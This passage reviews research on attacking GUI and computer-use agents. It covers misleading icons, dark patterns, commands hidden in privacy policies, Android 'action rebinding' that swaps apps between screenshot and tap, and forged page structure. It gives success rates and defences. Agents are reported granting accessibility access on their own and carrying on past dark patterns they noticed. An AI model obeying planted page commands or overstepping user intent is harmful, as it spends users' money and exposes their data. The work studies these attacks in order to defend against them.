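In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary interface icons can mislead a model without any written message. They added the icons to a screenshot, gave the model a one-step instruction, and checked whether it still clicked the right element.

A second model received the screenshot, the instruction and the position of the correct element, and proposed what icon to add and where. Software then found a matching icon in a large collection taken from real interfaces and pasted it in. The new icon could not cover the correct element or look almost identical to it. If the attack failed, the software kept the most promising version of the screenshot and added more icons to it, for up to five rounds of three attempts.

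The researchers tested 19 models on 885 screenshots and, for each model, counted only those it handled correctly before the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, but the attack still made it miss the correct element on about 22% of screenshots within the five rounds, compared with about 3% for icons chosen and placed at random. On about 15% of screenshots, Claude clicked one of the added icons, which is worse than a simple miss because an attacker could decide what that icon does.

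Larger models were not always safer. In the general-purpose Qwen3-VL family, the miss rate fell from about 38% for the smallest model to about 25% for the largest. But in OpenCUA, a family built to operate computers, it rose from about 52% for the smaller model to 58% for the larger one. Yang and colleagues suggest that specialised training may teach models to rely on an icon's shape and position, the cues this attack imitates.

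The experiment favors the attacker, who knows which element is correct, can put icons almost anywhere and can try repeatedly. After the first round of three attempts, Claude's miss rate was only about 7%. A seller who controls the pictures in one listing could not place an icon beside the checkout button, although the website's owner could. The test also covers only single clicks, and an agent working through a whole task might notice that the wrong page had opened and go back. The result still matters because each icon is harmless on its own, so a filter for malicious content would not flag it.

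### Which deceptions also fool people

Zhang and colleagues argue that people would usually recognise their pop-ups, but did not test this with people. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, gave the same altered web pages to six agents and 39 people. They took 39 tasks, such as looking up a flight booking, from 19 real websites and altered each in six ways to make 234 pages. Each person did six tasks using an invented identity. The table gives the attack success rate for three of the agents and for people.

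| Deception | OpenAI Operator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in a privacy policy | 18% | 67% | 74% | 90% |
| Form field asking for irrelevant private data | 8% | 23% | 77% | 74% |
| Link to a phishing page | 0% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Paid membership already switched on | 74% | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| Emotional appeal to switch on a paid membership | 0% | 3% | 3% | 69% |
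| Link that freezes the page | 0% | 13% | 18% | 10% |

The figures for people are uncertain in two rows because the paper's results table and text differ. For the membership that was already switched on, the table gives 77%, but the text gives 36% and concludes that people are more cautious than agents. The study therefore doesn't show whether they are. For the emotional appeal, the table gives 69% and the text 67%, which makes no real difference.

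The agents' results on both membership tests are probably due to their concentrating on the task and leaving other settings as they find them. This protects the user when the membership is off by default but costs the user money when it is on by default. It was much easier to persuade people than agents to switch it on. Operator's low rates also came with frequent stops to ask for confirmation, and it completed only 26% to 51% of its tasks.

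People and agents can fail on the same page for opposite reasons. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the privacy policy, probably without reading it closely, while the agents read the fine print and often obeyed the command hidden in it. The attack success rates for the two groups measure slightly different things. An attack on an agent succeeded if the agent carried out the command, and an attack on a person succeeded if the person accepted the policy and then entered inappropriate private data.

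A preselected membership is an example of a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users towards something they did not want. The attacker here is usually the website's owner. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested dark patterns on newer models, using 600 generated tasks and 100 from saved copies of real sites. On the generated tasks, the designs worked on GPT-5 71% of the time, on Gemini 2.5 Pro 76%, on Claude Sonnet 4 68% and on OpenAI's o3 60%, compared with 31% for people. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never reached the unwanted outcome.

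The gap between agents and people depended on the type of misleading design. Claims about a product's popularity worked on agents 60% to 94% of the time and on people 18% of the time. Extra items or charges slipped into an order worked on agents 50% to 86% of the time and on people 55% of the time. Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and more reasoning made agents more susceptible. But the designs misled GPT-5 somewhat less often than the older GPT-4o, which they misled 79% of the time.

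*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller difference between agents and people. The researchers added dark patterns to 55 live consumer websites and tested five agents and 29 people, most of whom did not notice the changes. Both groups avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half of the time. Both avoided fake claims of popularity more than 85% of the time, although such claims had worked very well on the agents in DECEPTICON.

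Differences in how researchers build deceptions may explain much of this disagreement. DECEPTICON's designers tested each generated page on an agent in a process meant to make the deceptions harder to avoid, but they ran only one round of it. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) warns against comparing agents in one study with people in another, because the designs, interfaces and scenarios differ. Agents and people most clearly share a weakness for preselected options, which often worked on both groups in SusBench, where they faced the same designs.

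That weakness limits what a user can achieve by watching the agent work. Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 types of dark pattern on agents, on people and on people supervising agents. Supervision helped avoid the deceptions but narrowed the supervisors' attention and increased their mental effort. The agents sometimes recognised a dark pattern but carried on because they put finishing the task first. A supervisor could stop an agent from erasing an app's data, but may well miss a ticked box they would also have missed when shopping alone.

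## Screens that change between the agent's look and its tap

The model has a chance to recognise a fake pop-up because the pop-up has to be on the screen when the agent looks. An attacker can avoid this by changing the screen after the agent looks but before it taps. The agent then acts on the changed screen using a decision that was right for the earlier one. This breaks the third assumption, that the screen is unchanged when the agent acts.

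### Checking first and acting later

Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case in Unix-style file systems. A program with special privileges correctly finds that a file is safe to open, then opens it by name. Because a name is not a fixed reference to a file, an attacker can make it point to a different file between the two steps, and the program opens that one with its own privileges.

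Operating systems have two main remedies. A program can get a stable reference to the file itself and use that reference for all its later work, or it can combine the check and the use in a single atomic operation, meaning that nothing else can happen partway through it.

For an agent, the screenshot is the check, the tap is the use, and a pair of coordinates takes the place of the file name. The time between the screenshot and the tap is the observation-to-action gap. Qian and colleagues call the agent's assumption visual atomicity and write it as:

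S(T_obs) = S(T_act)

Here S(t) is the state of the screen at time t, T_obs is the moment the agent captures the screen, and T_act is the moment it acts. Taken literally, the equation fails whenever a clock on the screen ticks over, which is usually harmless. Jiang and colleagues use a narrower condition. If Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to when the screen is in state s, the agent is in danger when:

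Bind(a, S(T_obs)) ≠ Bind(a, S(T_act))

This covers a button that has moved, and also a "Buy" button that has stayed put while the price beside it has risen.

A changing screen can make an agent misclick even without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues found that an advert on the Forbes home page loads late and can cover the spot an agent is about to click. Chen and Wang (*One Step, Four Clocks*, 2026) asked an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-27B to click a slowly moving balloon. The agent hit the balloon in all 100 trials when it was paused until the model finished. When the balloon kept moving at 8 pixels a second, the agent missed every time, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

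### A tap meant for the notes app

Qian and colleagues turned this accident into an attack on Android phones, which they call Action Rebinding. In their example, a user asks an agent to write "Hello" in a notes app that the attacker made. The agent opens the app, captures the screen and decides to tap the new-note button. While the model is working, the notes app has Android bring a shopping app to the front. The shopping app's purchase button is where the new-note button was, so the agent's tap buys something.

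Neither screen contains false text, and the agent reasons correctly about the screen it saw. The shopping app accepts the tap because the user has authorised the agent. For this reason, Liu and colleagues count such timing errors among the causes of what they call the visual confused deputy.

The attacker needs the user to install the notes app and then give the agent a task in it. The app has no sensitive permissions and cannot read the agent's prompts, but the attacker can use a similar phone beforehand to learn where the target app's buttons are and how long the agent usually takes. The attacker would also want to strike only when nobody is watching, because a person would see the shopping app appear. Qian and colleagues suggest that the notes app could look for signs of an agent, such as mechanically regular taps or a phone lying completely still, but they report no test of this.

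The example is also simpler than the real attack. In the experiments, an online purchase took several redirected taps.

### Why the wrong app receives the tap

Qian and colleagues trace the attack to four features of phone agents. The first is unavoidable delay, since the model needs time to process each screen and the phone keeps running meanwhile. The second is that Android delivers a tap to whatever is at the chosen coordinates when the tap arrives, and the agent cannot specify which app should receive it.

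The third feature is the agents' reliance on coordinates. Apps built with different tools often lack stable labels for their buttons, so a general-purpose agent finds a button by its appearance and taps its position. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents. Three selected elements through the page structure and resisted every layout change. If the element had moved, the click still reached it, and if it had disappeared, the click usually failed. The other seven, including Midscene, which could read the page structure, clicked coordinates and were misled by every layout change. All ten agents failed when a price changed or a one-time code expired, because the right element was still there but its content was out of date.

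The fourth feature is the agent's persistence, which allows the attack to repeat. An agent that finds itself in the wrong app usually tries to get back to its task, often by reopening the notes app. The notes app can then show a button in a new position and switch to the shopping app again. Android normally keeps a background app's screen as it was, so the shopping app is still on the page the previous tap opened.

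Qian and colleagues found that restricting an agent to a few approved apps helped the attacker. The restricted agent treated the shopping app as an error and immediately returned to the notes app without investigating.

### Six agents and 15 tasks

The researchers tested six open-source Android agents on 15 unauthorised tasks, which included sending a text message, installing an app, starting a screen recording and deleting all files. Four could attempt every task, and the other two could not make purchases. The gap column in the table shows the range of averages across three tasks. The next column shows how often the agent returned to the attacker's app after a redirected tap. Longer attacks depend on this return.

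| Agent | Attacks that worked | Observation-to-action gap | Returned to attacker's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 15 of 15 | 10.96–15.43 s | 100% |
| Droidrun | 15 of 15 | 10.95–11.98 s | 100% |
| mobile-use | 14 of 14 | 9.90–11.19 s | 45.7% |
| mobiagent | 13 of 14 | 5.50–5.58 s | 100% |
| AutoGLM | 13 of 15 | 4.18–5.18 s | 45.7% |
| AppAgent | 10 of 15 | not given | not given |

Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents. The gap between an agent's look at the screen and its tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, far longer than a phone needs to switch apps. The gap was also stable for each agent, so an attacker who had measured it in advance would know when to switch apps.

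Longer attacks were less reliable. Some agents returned to their task by pressing the back button, which did not always lead to the notes app. The researchers worked around this by having the notes app post a notification over the back button, so that the agent tapped the notification instead. This did not work on AppAgent, which picks its targets from the page structure, where Android does not list notifications. That limitation protected AppAgent's user, as all five attacks that failed against the agent had several steps.

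Sometimes the attacker only needed the notes app to open the phone's accessibility settings. Agents often went through the remaining menus and granted the access themselves, reasoning that the notes app needed it. Android deliberately makes this process cumbersome because the access is so powerful. Qian and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

They also submitted the attacking app to malware scanners, and none of the 67 engines on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged it. Another tool did mark its link to the messaging app as suspicious. The missed detections are unsurprising, since the app's own code does little more than open other apps, as many ordinary apps do.

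The researchers tested only target apps known to keep their state in the background. They used the same model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, in every agent that allowed a choice, so the experiment reflects differences in agent software more than differences in models. They did not test the assistants that phone makers build into their devices.

### Confirmation dialogs

A confirmation dialog makes the attack harder because the agent has to look at the screen again. Qian and colleagues tested this with a dialog asking whether to delete all selected files. When the dialog followed a generic screen in the notes app, the agents accepted it in only one of 60 trials. They usually recognised that it had nothing to do with their task.

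The researchers then changed the earlier screen to display a message that the cache was full and a request that the agent clear cached files. Agents then accepted the same dialog in 34 of 60 trials, ranging from three out of ten for Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent to ten out of ten for AutoGLM. The researchers write in their introduction that this preparation raised the success rate "from 0% to 100%", but that is true only of AutoGLM. Overall, the rate rose from about 2% to 57%.

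This part of the attack relies on deception as well as timing. The agent sees the real dialog and accepts it because the notes app has given a false reason for it, much like the false error messages that third parties can plant in apps. A model that was better at spotting deception could refuse, though no amount of skill would help it with the first redirected tap. Confirmation dialogs are therefore useful protection, but only for actions that have them. In these experiments, sending a text message took one redirected tap.

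### More time to think

Making an agent reason for longer before it acts may help it recognise a planted command, but cannot help it detect a change made after the screenshot. It also lengthens the gap between the screenshot and the tap. Qian and colleagues warn that forced reasoning delays give attackers more opportunity, although they did not vary the delay to measure the effect.

The extra time probably matters little for the paper's own attack, because even the shortest gap between look and tap was long enough. It matters more for changes that nobody has timed to catch the agent, such as an incoming call or an advert that loads late. If such events are rare and random, doubling the gap roughly doubles the chance that one falls within it.

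Chen and Wang measured the harm from additional thinking more directly. When the screen changed while the model was working, they either kept the original action, ran the model again on a newer screenshot, or updated only the outdated detail, such as the click position. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the detail |
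|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and stops | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, running the model again turned complete success into complete failure, because the balloon kept moving during the added delay of up to 6.1 seconds. Rerunning the model worked well only if the screen then stayed still. Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second.

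The quick update works only if the intended action is still right. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reversed while the model was working, so the agent needed to make a new decision. The updates were also written separately for each task. A general rule that moved a click to the nearest matching button might help an attacker who could add such a button to the screen.

Faster agents would leave less time between the look and the tap. Chen and Wang's control software cut the delay by 85.5% compared with an existing agent running the same model. But a computer can draw a new window in tens of milliseconds, so speed alone is unlikely to stop an attacker who chooses when the screen changes.

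### The same gap on a desktop computer

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the gap between look and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu desktop. Over ten tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. This is close to the range on Android, even though the agents and models were different.

Xu assumes that the attacker can already run code in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious program or browser extension. The code needs no administrator rights, but it may already be able to read the user's files, so it has much more access than the Android notes app. Jiang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker in their browser study, one who only controls a website that the agent visits.

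Xu tested three kinds of manipulation, each of which began soon after the agent's screenshot:

- A new window appeared on top of the user's work. It was a banner in the corner, a dialog in the centre or a window that filled the screen.
- A hidden window rose over the "Place Order" button of a shopping page, with a button for a money transfer in its place.
- An invisible layer became active in the shopping page, caught the click on "Place Order" and sent the form to the attacker's address.

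Claude's clicks never landed on the banner or the central dialog, although the dialog often stopped it from continuing. The table shows how often the other manipulations redirected the agent's click.

| Manipulation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen window | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window rises over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible layer in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

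The hidden window worked less well against the other two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus, because Xu had placed it where Claude usually clicks. They clicked slightly lower and often missed it. Xu expects that repositioning the window for each model would make the attack succeed nearly every time. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that this attack depends on knowing where the model usually clicks. The invisible layer covered the whole page, so it worked wherever the agent clicked.

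### Looking again just before the click

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot immediately before the click. It compares the area around the target with the first screenshot, then compares the rest of the screen, and finally checks for suspicious new windows. If it finds a significant difference, it cancels the click. The checks take less than a tenth of a second because they use simple image comparisons. Xu estimates that asking a model to check again would add about five seconds, nearly as long as the gap between the agent's look and its click.

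With Claude, the check stopped all 135 attacks that used new windows and all 45 that used the hidden window. It also caught the hidden window every time with the other two models. It missed almost every attack that used the invisible layer, because the page looked the same before and after the change. With Claude, it cancelled one of those 45 clicks, apparently because of an unrelated browser animation.

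The check raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but those took place on a quiet desktop. It reacts to changes in even a very small share of the screen, so a video or a rotating advert could probably stop an agent repeatedly. If the agent reran its model after each stop, a busy page might always change again before the agent could act.

The browser check that Jiang and colleagues built monitors the page structure and layout while the model is working. If either has changed by the time the agent is ready to act, the check cancels the action and alerts the user. Without the check, the agent used in this experiment failed in all 14 test cases, whether or not its system prompt warned it about page updates. With the check, no attack succeeded in ten runs of each case. But a check inside the browser cannot detect a window that another program puts on top, and ordinary advert updates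 can trigger it unnecessarily.

Even this check leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last look and the click. Jiang and colleagues consider that gap impractical to exploit because an attacker cannot predict when the model will finish. In Xu's desktop tests with the hidden window, however, Claude's gaps had a standard deviation of 0.52 seconds. If they followed a normal distribution, a single well-timed change would land in a 0.13-second window about 10% of the time. The attacker would risk discovery, since an early change would set off the check, but a chance of that size is not negligible for a bank transfer.

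An attacker can also alter the screenshot itself. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied five phone agents that run on a computer and control the phone through Android's debugging tools. Four of them saved each screenshot in a predictable place in the phone's shared storage before fetching it, which left a second gap of 50 to 500 milliseconds. During that gap, a malicious app with permission to use the storage could alter the picture. A check that took its second screenshot the same way could also receive an altered picture. The researchers recommend keeping screenshots in memory and monitoring which app screen is in front.

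### Tying a tap to one app

A more reliable remedy, like the old one for files, would use a stable reference instead of coordinates. When the software takes a screenshot, it would have to record which app and window are shown, then send that identity with the tap. The operating system would have to compare it with the window about to receive the tap and deliver or refuse the tap, all in a single step. If the agent checked the app's identity first and tapped afterwards, the window could still change in between.

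Android's developers have already built part of this. The Android Open Source Project's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* added a mode in which a simulated tap succeeds only if the receiving window belongs to a specified app. In the notes example, Android would refuse the tap because the window in front belonged to the shopping app. But Android grants the permission to simulate taps this way to the system and the debugging shell, so an agent installed as an ordinary app could not use this mode.

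Google is also preparing a separate way for phone makers' preinstalled assistants to operate apps. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the assistant can request a session with up to six apps, which the user has to approve. The apps then run in the background on a virtual display, where the assistant captures the screen and sends its taps. Android Authority reports that each session also has its own virtual input devices. This should prevent the notes app from putting the shopping app under a tap, provided that Android keeps unapproved apps off the virtual display. It may not help if the user has approved both apps for the same task, and it doesn't cover agents from other developers, including the six that Qian and colleagues attacked.

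Tying the tap to an app also doesn't protect against changes inside that app. If a ticket rises from $500 to $700 while the model is working, the tap still goes to the right button in the right app. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent attach a condition to an action, such as a condition on an element's identity, position or content, and that the browser carry out the action only if the condition still holds. An agent buying the ticket would have to include the price in that condition, so it would need to know which details on the page its decision depended on.

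## When the picture of a page and its underlying structure disagree

A condition on the ticket's price protects the user only if the agent reads the right price. Many agents receive the price in both the screenshot and the page structure, and the fourth assumption is that the two agree. When they differed in tests, models often followed the structure even though they could read the screenshot correctly.

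### Changing one view at a time

In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang and colleagues asked models 735 questions, or probes, about real screens from websites, phone apps and desktop programs. Each probe concerns one visible fact, such as the text on a highlighted button. In one probe, the button reads "Reservations" in the screenshot. The researchers changed the text to "Budget Truck" in the page structure only, then asked the model to choose between the two.

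They also asked the question with the screenshot alone, with the structure alone, and with two matching views. Only one view changed at a time, so any change in the answer had to come from that view. They always counted the value a person would see on the screen as correct.

The researchers created the disagreement in 230 of the probes, and another 30 were controls. The rest used possible disagreements in unedited material, with 250 from a collection of Android screens and the 225 from live websites.

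### How often models abandon a correct reading

A model might follow the structure simply because it cannot read the picture. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues looked only at the probes that a model had answered correctly from the screenshot alone. The Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG) is the share of those probes on which the model switches to the false value once it also has the altered structure:

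PFG = (1 / |C|) × Σ_{i ∈ C} 1[ŷ_i = b_i]

C is the set of probes the model answered correctly from the screenshot alone, and |C| is the number of probes in that set. For probe i, ŷ_i is the model's answer when it has both views, and b_i is the false value in the structure. The term in square brackets is 1 if ŷ_i and b_i are the same and 0 otherwise.

InternVL3-8B, a small open model, read about 107 of the 120 probes about website text correctly from the screenshot. When it was also given the altered structure, it gave the false value on about 80 of those 107, a gap of 0.75. This was the largest gap among the seven models, followed by 0.69 for GPT-4o, 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and, at the low end, 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two people who saw both views chose the false value on 5% of 40 such probes.

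The models seem to copy the false text directly. When the researchers blanked out the part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input that spelled the false value, 63% of its wrong answers reverted to what the picture showed. When they blanked out the same amount of random structure text, only 3% did.

The prompt also affects whether a model follows the picture or the structure. GPT-5.4 followed the structure 55% of the time with the standard prompt but 24% when the image came first. Telling it that the screenshot was authoritative reduced its gap from 0.51 to 0.05. A developer who knows about the problem can therefore correct much of it when the model only has to answer a question, but this was harder when the model had to click something.

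Relying on the structure is often sensible. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot, two models did little better than chance, at 54% and 59%. Giving them the correct structure raised their accuracy to 95% and 100%. But models still rely on the structure when the picture is clear.

### Out-of-date and invisible elements

In the unedited website probes, when an element's hidden label or tooltip differed from its visible text, models gave the hidden text as their answer at most 8% of the time. They gave outdated values much more often for tickers, clocks and counters that had changed between the capture of the structure and the screenshot. The rate ranged from 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88% for InternVL3-8B.

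Only 42 probes from 11 sites were of this second kind, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the same fault can occur on any page that updates itself if software captures the structure slightly before the screenshot. This disagreement is already in the input when the model starts working, unlike a mismatch caused by the screen changing while the model works.

A page structure can also list elements that aren't on the screen. Two people checked the 250 candidates from Android and agreed that 114 were absent. Three of the four open models reported these elements as visible 75% to 99% of the time. The fourth, Qwen3-VL-30B, did so only 19% of the time, but it gave the outdated value on 76% of the stale website probes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not solve the problem. Four open models are weak evidence for that, and none of the seven models was among the strongest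 of late 2026.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong click

The researchers then had models click elements in an Android emulator and in small browser tasks called MiniWoB++. They swapped the text of two elements in the structure but left the screenshot and the elements' positions unchanged. When asked to click a named element, three open models chose the one falsely labeled with that name in the structure 80% to 100% of the time. When the screenshot and structure agreed, the models clicked the wrong element at most 5% of the time.

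To test whether agents notice a mistake on the next screen and recover, the researchers swapped the text only at the first step of 62 short browser episodes. Both views were accurate after that. After a wrong first click, models still completed the task 41% to 63% of the time if it needed only one click, but at most 3% of the time if it needed two or more. The choice of tasks may explain part of this difference, because 30 of the 62 episodes involved clicking buttons in a set order, where an early mistake may be impossible to undo.

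How an agent specifies its target greatly affects how often it follows the false structure. UGround and Aguvis, which are trained to answer with screen coordinates, followed it only 2% to 7% of the time. OS-Atlas, which comes from the same base model but picks a numbered entry from a list of elements, followed it 96% to 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four answer formats on the same Android screens.

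| How the model names its target | Follows the false structure | Wrong clicks when the views agree |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 11% | 43% |
| Element identifier | 64% | 12% |
| Number in the list | 90% | 4% |
| Text label | 98% | 2% |

Using coordinates protected this model from false labels but made it much worse at ordinary clicking. Coordinates are also riskier when a button moves before the click. A developer who switches formats to reduce the risk from either false labels or moving buttons may therefore increase the risk from the other.

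Having models answer with coordinates did not protect them against elements that exist only in the structure. The researchers added an entry to the structure's list of elements for something never drawn on the screen, then asked the model to act on it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked the listed location 84% of the time, and OS-Atlas did so every time. The list gives each element's position, so the models could probably copy the coordinates without finding anything in the picture. The published results for this test omit UGround and Aguvis.

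### Four approaches and their costs

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of running the agent on the same clicking tasks:

- The baseline had no protection.
- The second version told the model to trust the screenshot over the structure.
- The third required a certificate. The software cropped the picture around the proposed target, asked a model whether it showed the right thing, and refused the click if it did not. The idea comes from *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), which describes agents that need supporting evidence before they act.
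- The fourth, a consistency gate, made the same check but responded to a failure by searching the visible elements for the right one.

The table gives the ranges for four open models on the browser tasks with swapped text. A refused click counts as a failure to click the right element.

| Approach | Clicked the falsely labelled element | Failed to click the right element | Refused to click |
|---|---|---|---|
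| No protection | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0% |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0% |
| Certificate | 22–38% | 96–100% | 59–77% |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 0% |

The instruction barely helped, even though a similar one had worked well for GPT-5.4's answers. The researchers attribute the difference to the task, because a model that must pick a numbered entry still has to use the false list, but GPT-5.4 was not in this comparison.

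The certificate prevented most wrong clicks by stopping the agent from acting, which left the user's task undone. It also blocked legitimate clicks. Even when the picture and the structure agreed, it raised the error rate to 6–10% in the browser and as much as 48% on Android. That may be acceptable for a bank transfer, but few people would keep using an assistant that failed nearly half of their ordinary requests.

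The gate was the only approach that both prevented wrong clicks and completed more tasks. It needed about two extra model calls per click in the browser and 3.3 to 5.5 on Android. It also worked much less well on Android, where models using it still clicked the falsely labelled element 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 14% to 36% with the certificate. The gate takes element positions from the page's underlying structure, so false positions could defeat it.

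### Who could write to the structure

This study is a diagnostic test, not a demonstrated attack. The researchers edited the page's structure on its way to the model, which an ordinary outsider cannot do, and on the live websites the picture and the structure differed by accident. The failure rates measure how often a model fails when given a false structure, not how easily someone could supply one.

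A website's owner can write anything in its page structure. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) shows that text in a page's HTML, the code that defines its content, can reach an agent through the accessibility tree. On five sample websites, strings optimised to trigger the attacker's chosen action did so at least 83% of the time. A compromised browser extension could insert such text into someone else's site, as in the scenario behind Xu's attack on the shopping page, but this requires far more access than posting a comment.

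A comment usually appears in both the picture of a page and its structure. Many known attacks that work through the HTML also change both, according to the survey in *WAInjectBench* (2025). A seller who can only upload a product photo has the opposite access from the researchers, controlling part of the picture and none of the structure. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) assumes an attacker like this, but one who has studied the agent's code and model beforehand.

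### Adding a component and then attacking it

In an earlier experiment, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) also attacked agents through a product photo, to test whether additional components make agents safer. For *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, they created 200 attack tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a classified-advertising site and a forum. In the image attacks, the attacker could alter one picture, which took up less than 5% of the page, and the changes were too small for a person to notice. The attacker's goals included getting the agent to misreport a price or put an item in the user's cart.

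One common component, meant to improve the agent's perception, was a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture in text for the main model, GPT-4o. Because anyone could download the captioner, the attacker could calculate which changes to a picture would make it write a false description. This worked on 92% of captions and achieved the attacker's goal 31% of the time. Without a captioner to target, the attacker had to design the image using other models and hope that it also misled GPT-4o. That attack succeeded 10% of the time, or 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions.

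Wu and colleagues then added components that review the agent's decisions. An evaluator assesses a completed attempt and can trigger another, while a value function scores several possible actions before the agent takes one. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the new component received an accurate caption and when it received the attacker's.

| Agent with captioner | Truthful caption for the new component | False caption for the new component |
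|---|---|---|
| With evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| With value function | 26% | 38% |

Without the evaluator or the value function, attacks succeeded 31% of the time. Adding either component lowered that rate if the attacker could not reach it and raised the rate if the attacker could. The differences were five to seven points on at most 200 tasks, so they are not firmly established, but both components showed the same pattern. Attackers could also compromise an otherwise sound agent through either component alone, succeeding 8% of the time when only that component received the false caption.

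The researchers also had GPT-4o describe each picture separately, and replaced the captioner's description with GPT-4o's if the two disagreed. This cut the success of attacks on the captioner to nearly zero. But an attacker could target GPT-4o's descriptions instead. In an earlier test, 38% of these came out false, so the researchers give 38% as the upper limit on attack success. The check was also expensive, because it needed a separate model call for each picture and 70% of the pages had more than ten.

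### Whether a second view protects the agent

An agent that used only the picture or only the structure would never face a disagreement between them, but it would often perform worse. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that up to about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none in the newer of the interface collections it examined. For input controls, such as text boxes, the figure was 73%. The paper therefore recommends using the picture alongside the structure. Some researchers also expect a second view to make agents safer.

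In RedTeamCUA, Liao and colleagues gave agents the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, and the share of attacks completed fell from 66.2% to 54.2% for GPT-4o and from 31.2% to 16.4% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell in six of seven configurations and rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.5%, in the other, which was Operator with a user who stopped flagged attacks. The researchers suggest that models recognise a planted command more easily as text than in a picture.

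With both views, the dedicated computer-use agents also did worse at the user's tasks. Operator completed 60.6% of them, down from 76.8%. Lower skill could also reduce the number of attacks the agents completed, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because they attempted fewer attacks too.

Other tests had different results. In the phone test AgentHazard, planted text misled agents most often when they had both views. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found no significant difference on a calendar site, where attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the agent had only the accessibility tree and 10.5% when it also had a screenshot. That comparison used only about 105 runs for each version, and the agent rarely completed its normal task. None of the three studies required the model to compare the two views when it received both.

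A second view of a page helps an agent only if it contains the information that exposes the attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested pop-ups that looked like ordinary requests to sign in or prove that the user was human. The button led to the attacker's page or downloaded a file, and its destination appeared only in the HTML. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B completed the attacker's goal 92.0% of the time when given only a screenshot, and 89.3% of the time when also given a list of the page's elements. The list included each button's label and role but not its destination, which may explain why it helped so little.

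The same study tested a guard model from *WARD* (2026) that can read both the screenshot and the HTML. When protecting the agent with both views, the larger version still let 87.0% of the attacks through. After further training on the attack pages, it stopped every attack but also raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups. The false alarm rate was 38.9% for the agent with only screenshots, and both rates are too high for everyday use.

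Software that compares the picture of a page with its underlying structure does better against some attackers. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) disguised an advert as a cookie notice so that an agent would click it. A check against the page structure caught the trick in static Google banners, because the structure still marked them as adverts. It failed on HTML5 banners, which carry their own code and could replace the advert frame with one for a cookie notice. The researchers also had a second model check the first, but small changes to an advert's pixels got past both.

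Comparing the picture of a page with its underlying structure is most useful against an attacker who controls only one of them, such as a seller who uploads a product photo. The software still needs a rule for which one to use when they disagree, and if it always used the structure, it would sometimes act on outdated values. An attacker who can alter both can make them agree. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) found that attacks on images and text together worked better than attacks on either alone.

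A more reliable check would use information that the page cannot change. *Hallucination as Exploit* relies on the browser's or operating system's record of where content came from, and states that its guarantee no longer applies if an attacker controls that record as well as both views. An advertiser can rename a frame, but in a normal browser it cannot change the record of which site supplied the frame. If the software had passed that record to the check, the check would probably have identified the false cookie notice as coming from an advertiser.

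## Forged sender names, button identifiers and tool records

A browser's record of which site supplied an advert is good evidence because the page cannot change it. Agents also depend on many smaller records, such as the sender's name on an email, the number that identifies a button and the history of tools they have called. Legitimate software fills these in correctly, and the fifth assumption is that they are still genuine when the model reads them. Choi and colleagues showed that someone without access to that software can forge these records by posting a review or sending an email.

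### Trusted and untrusted data

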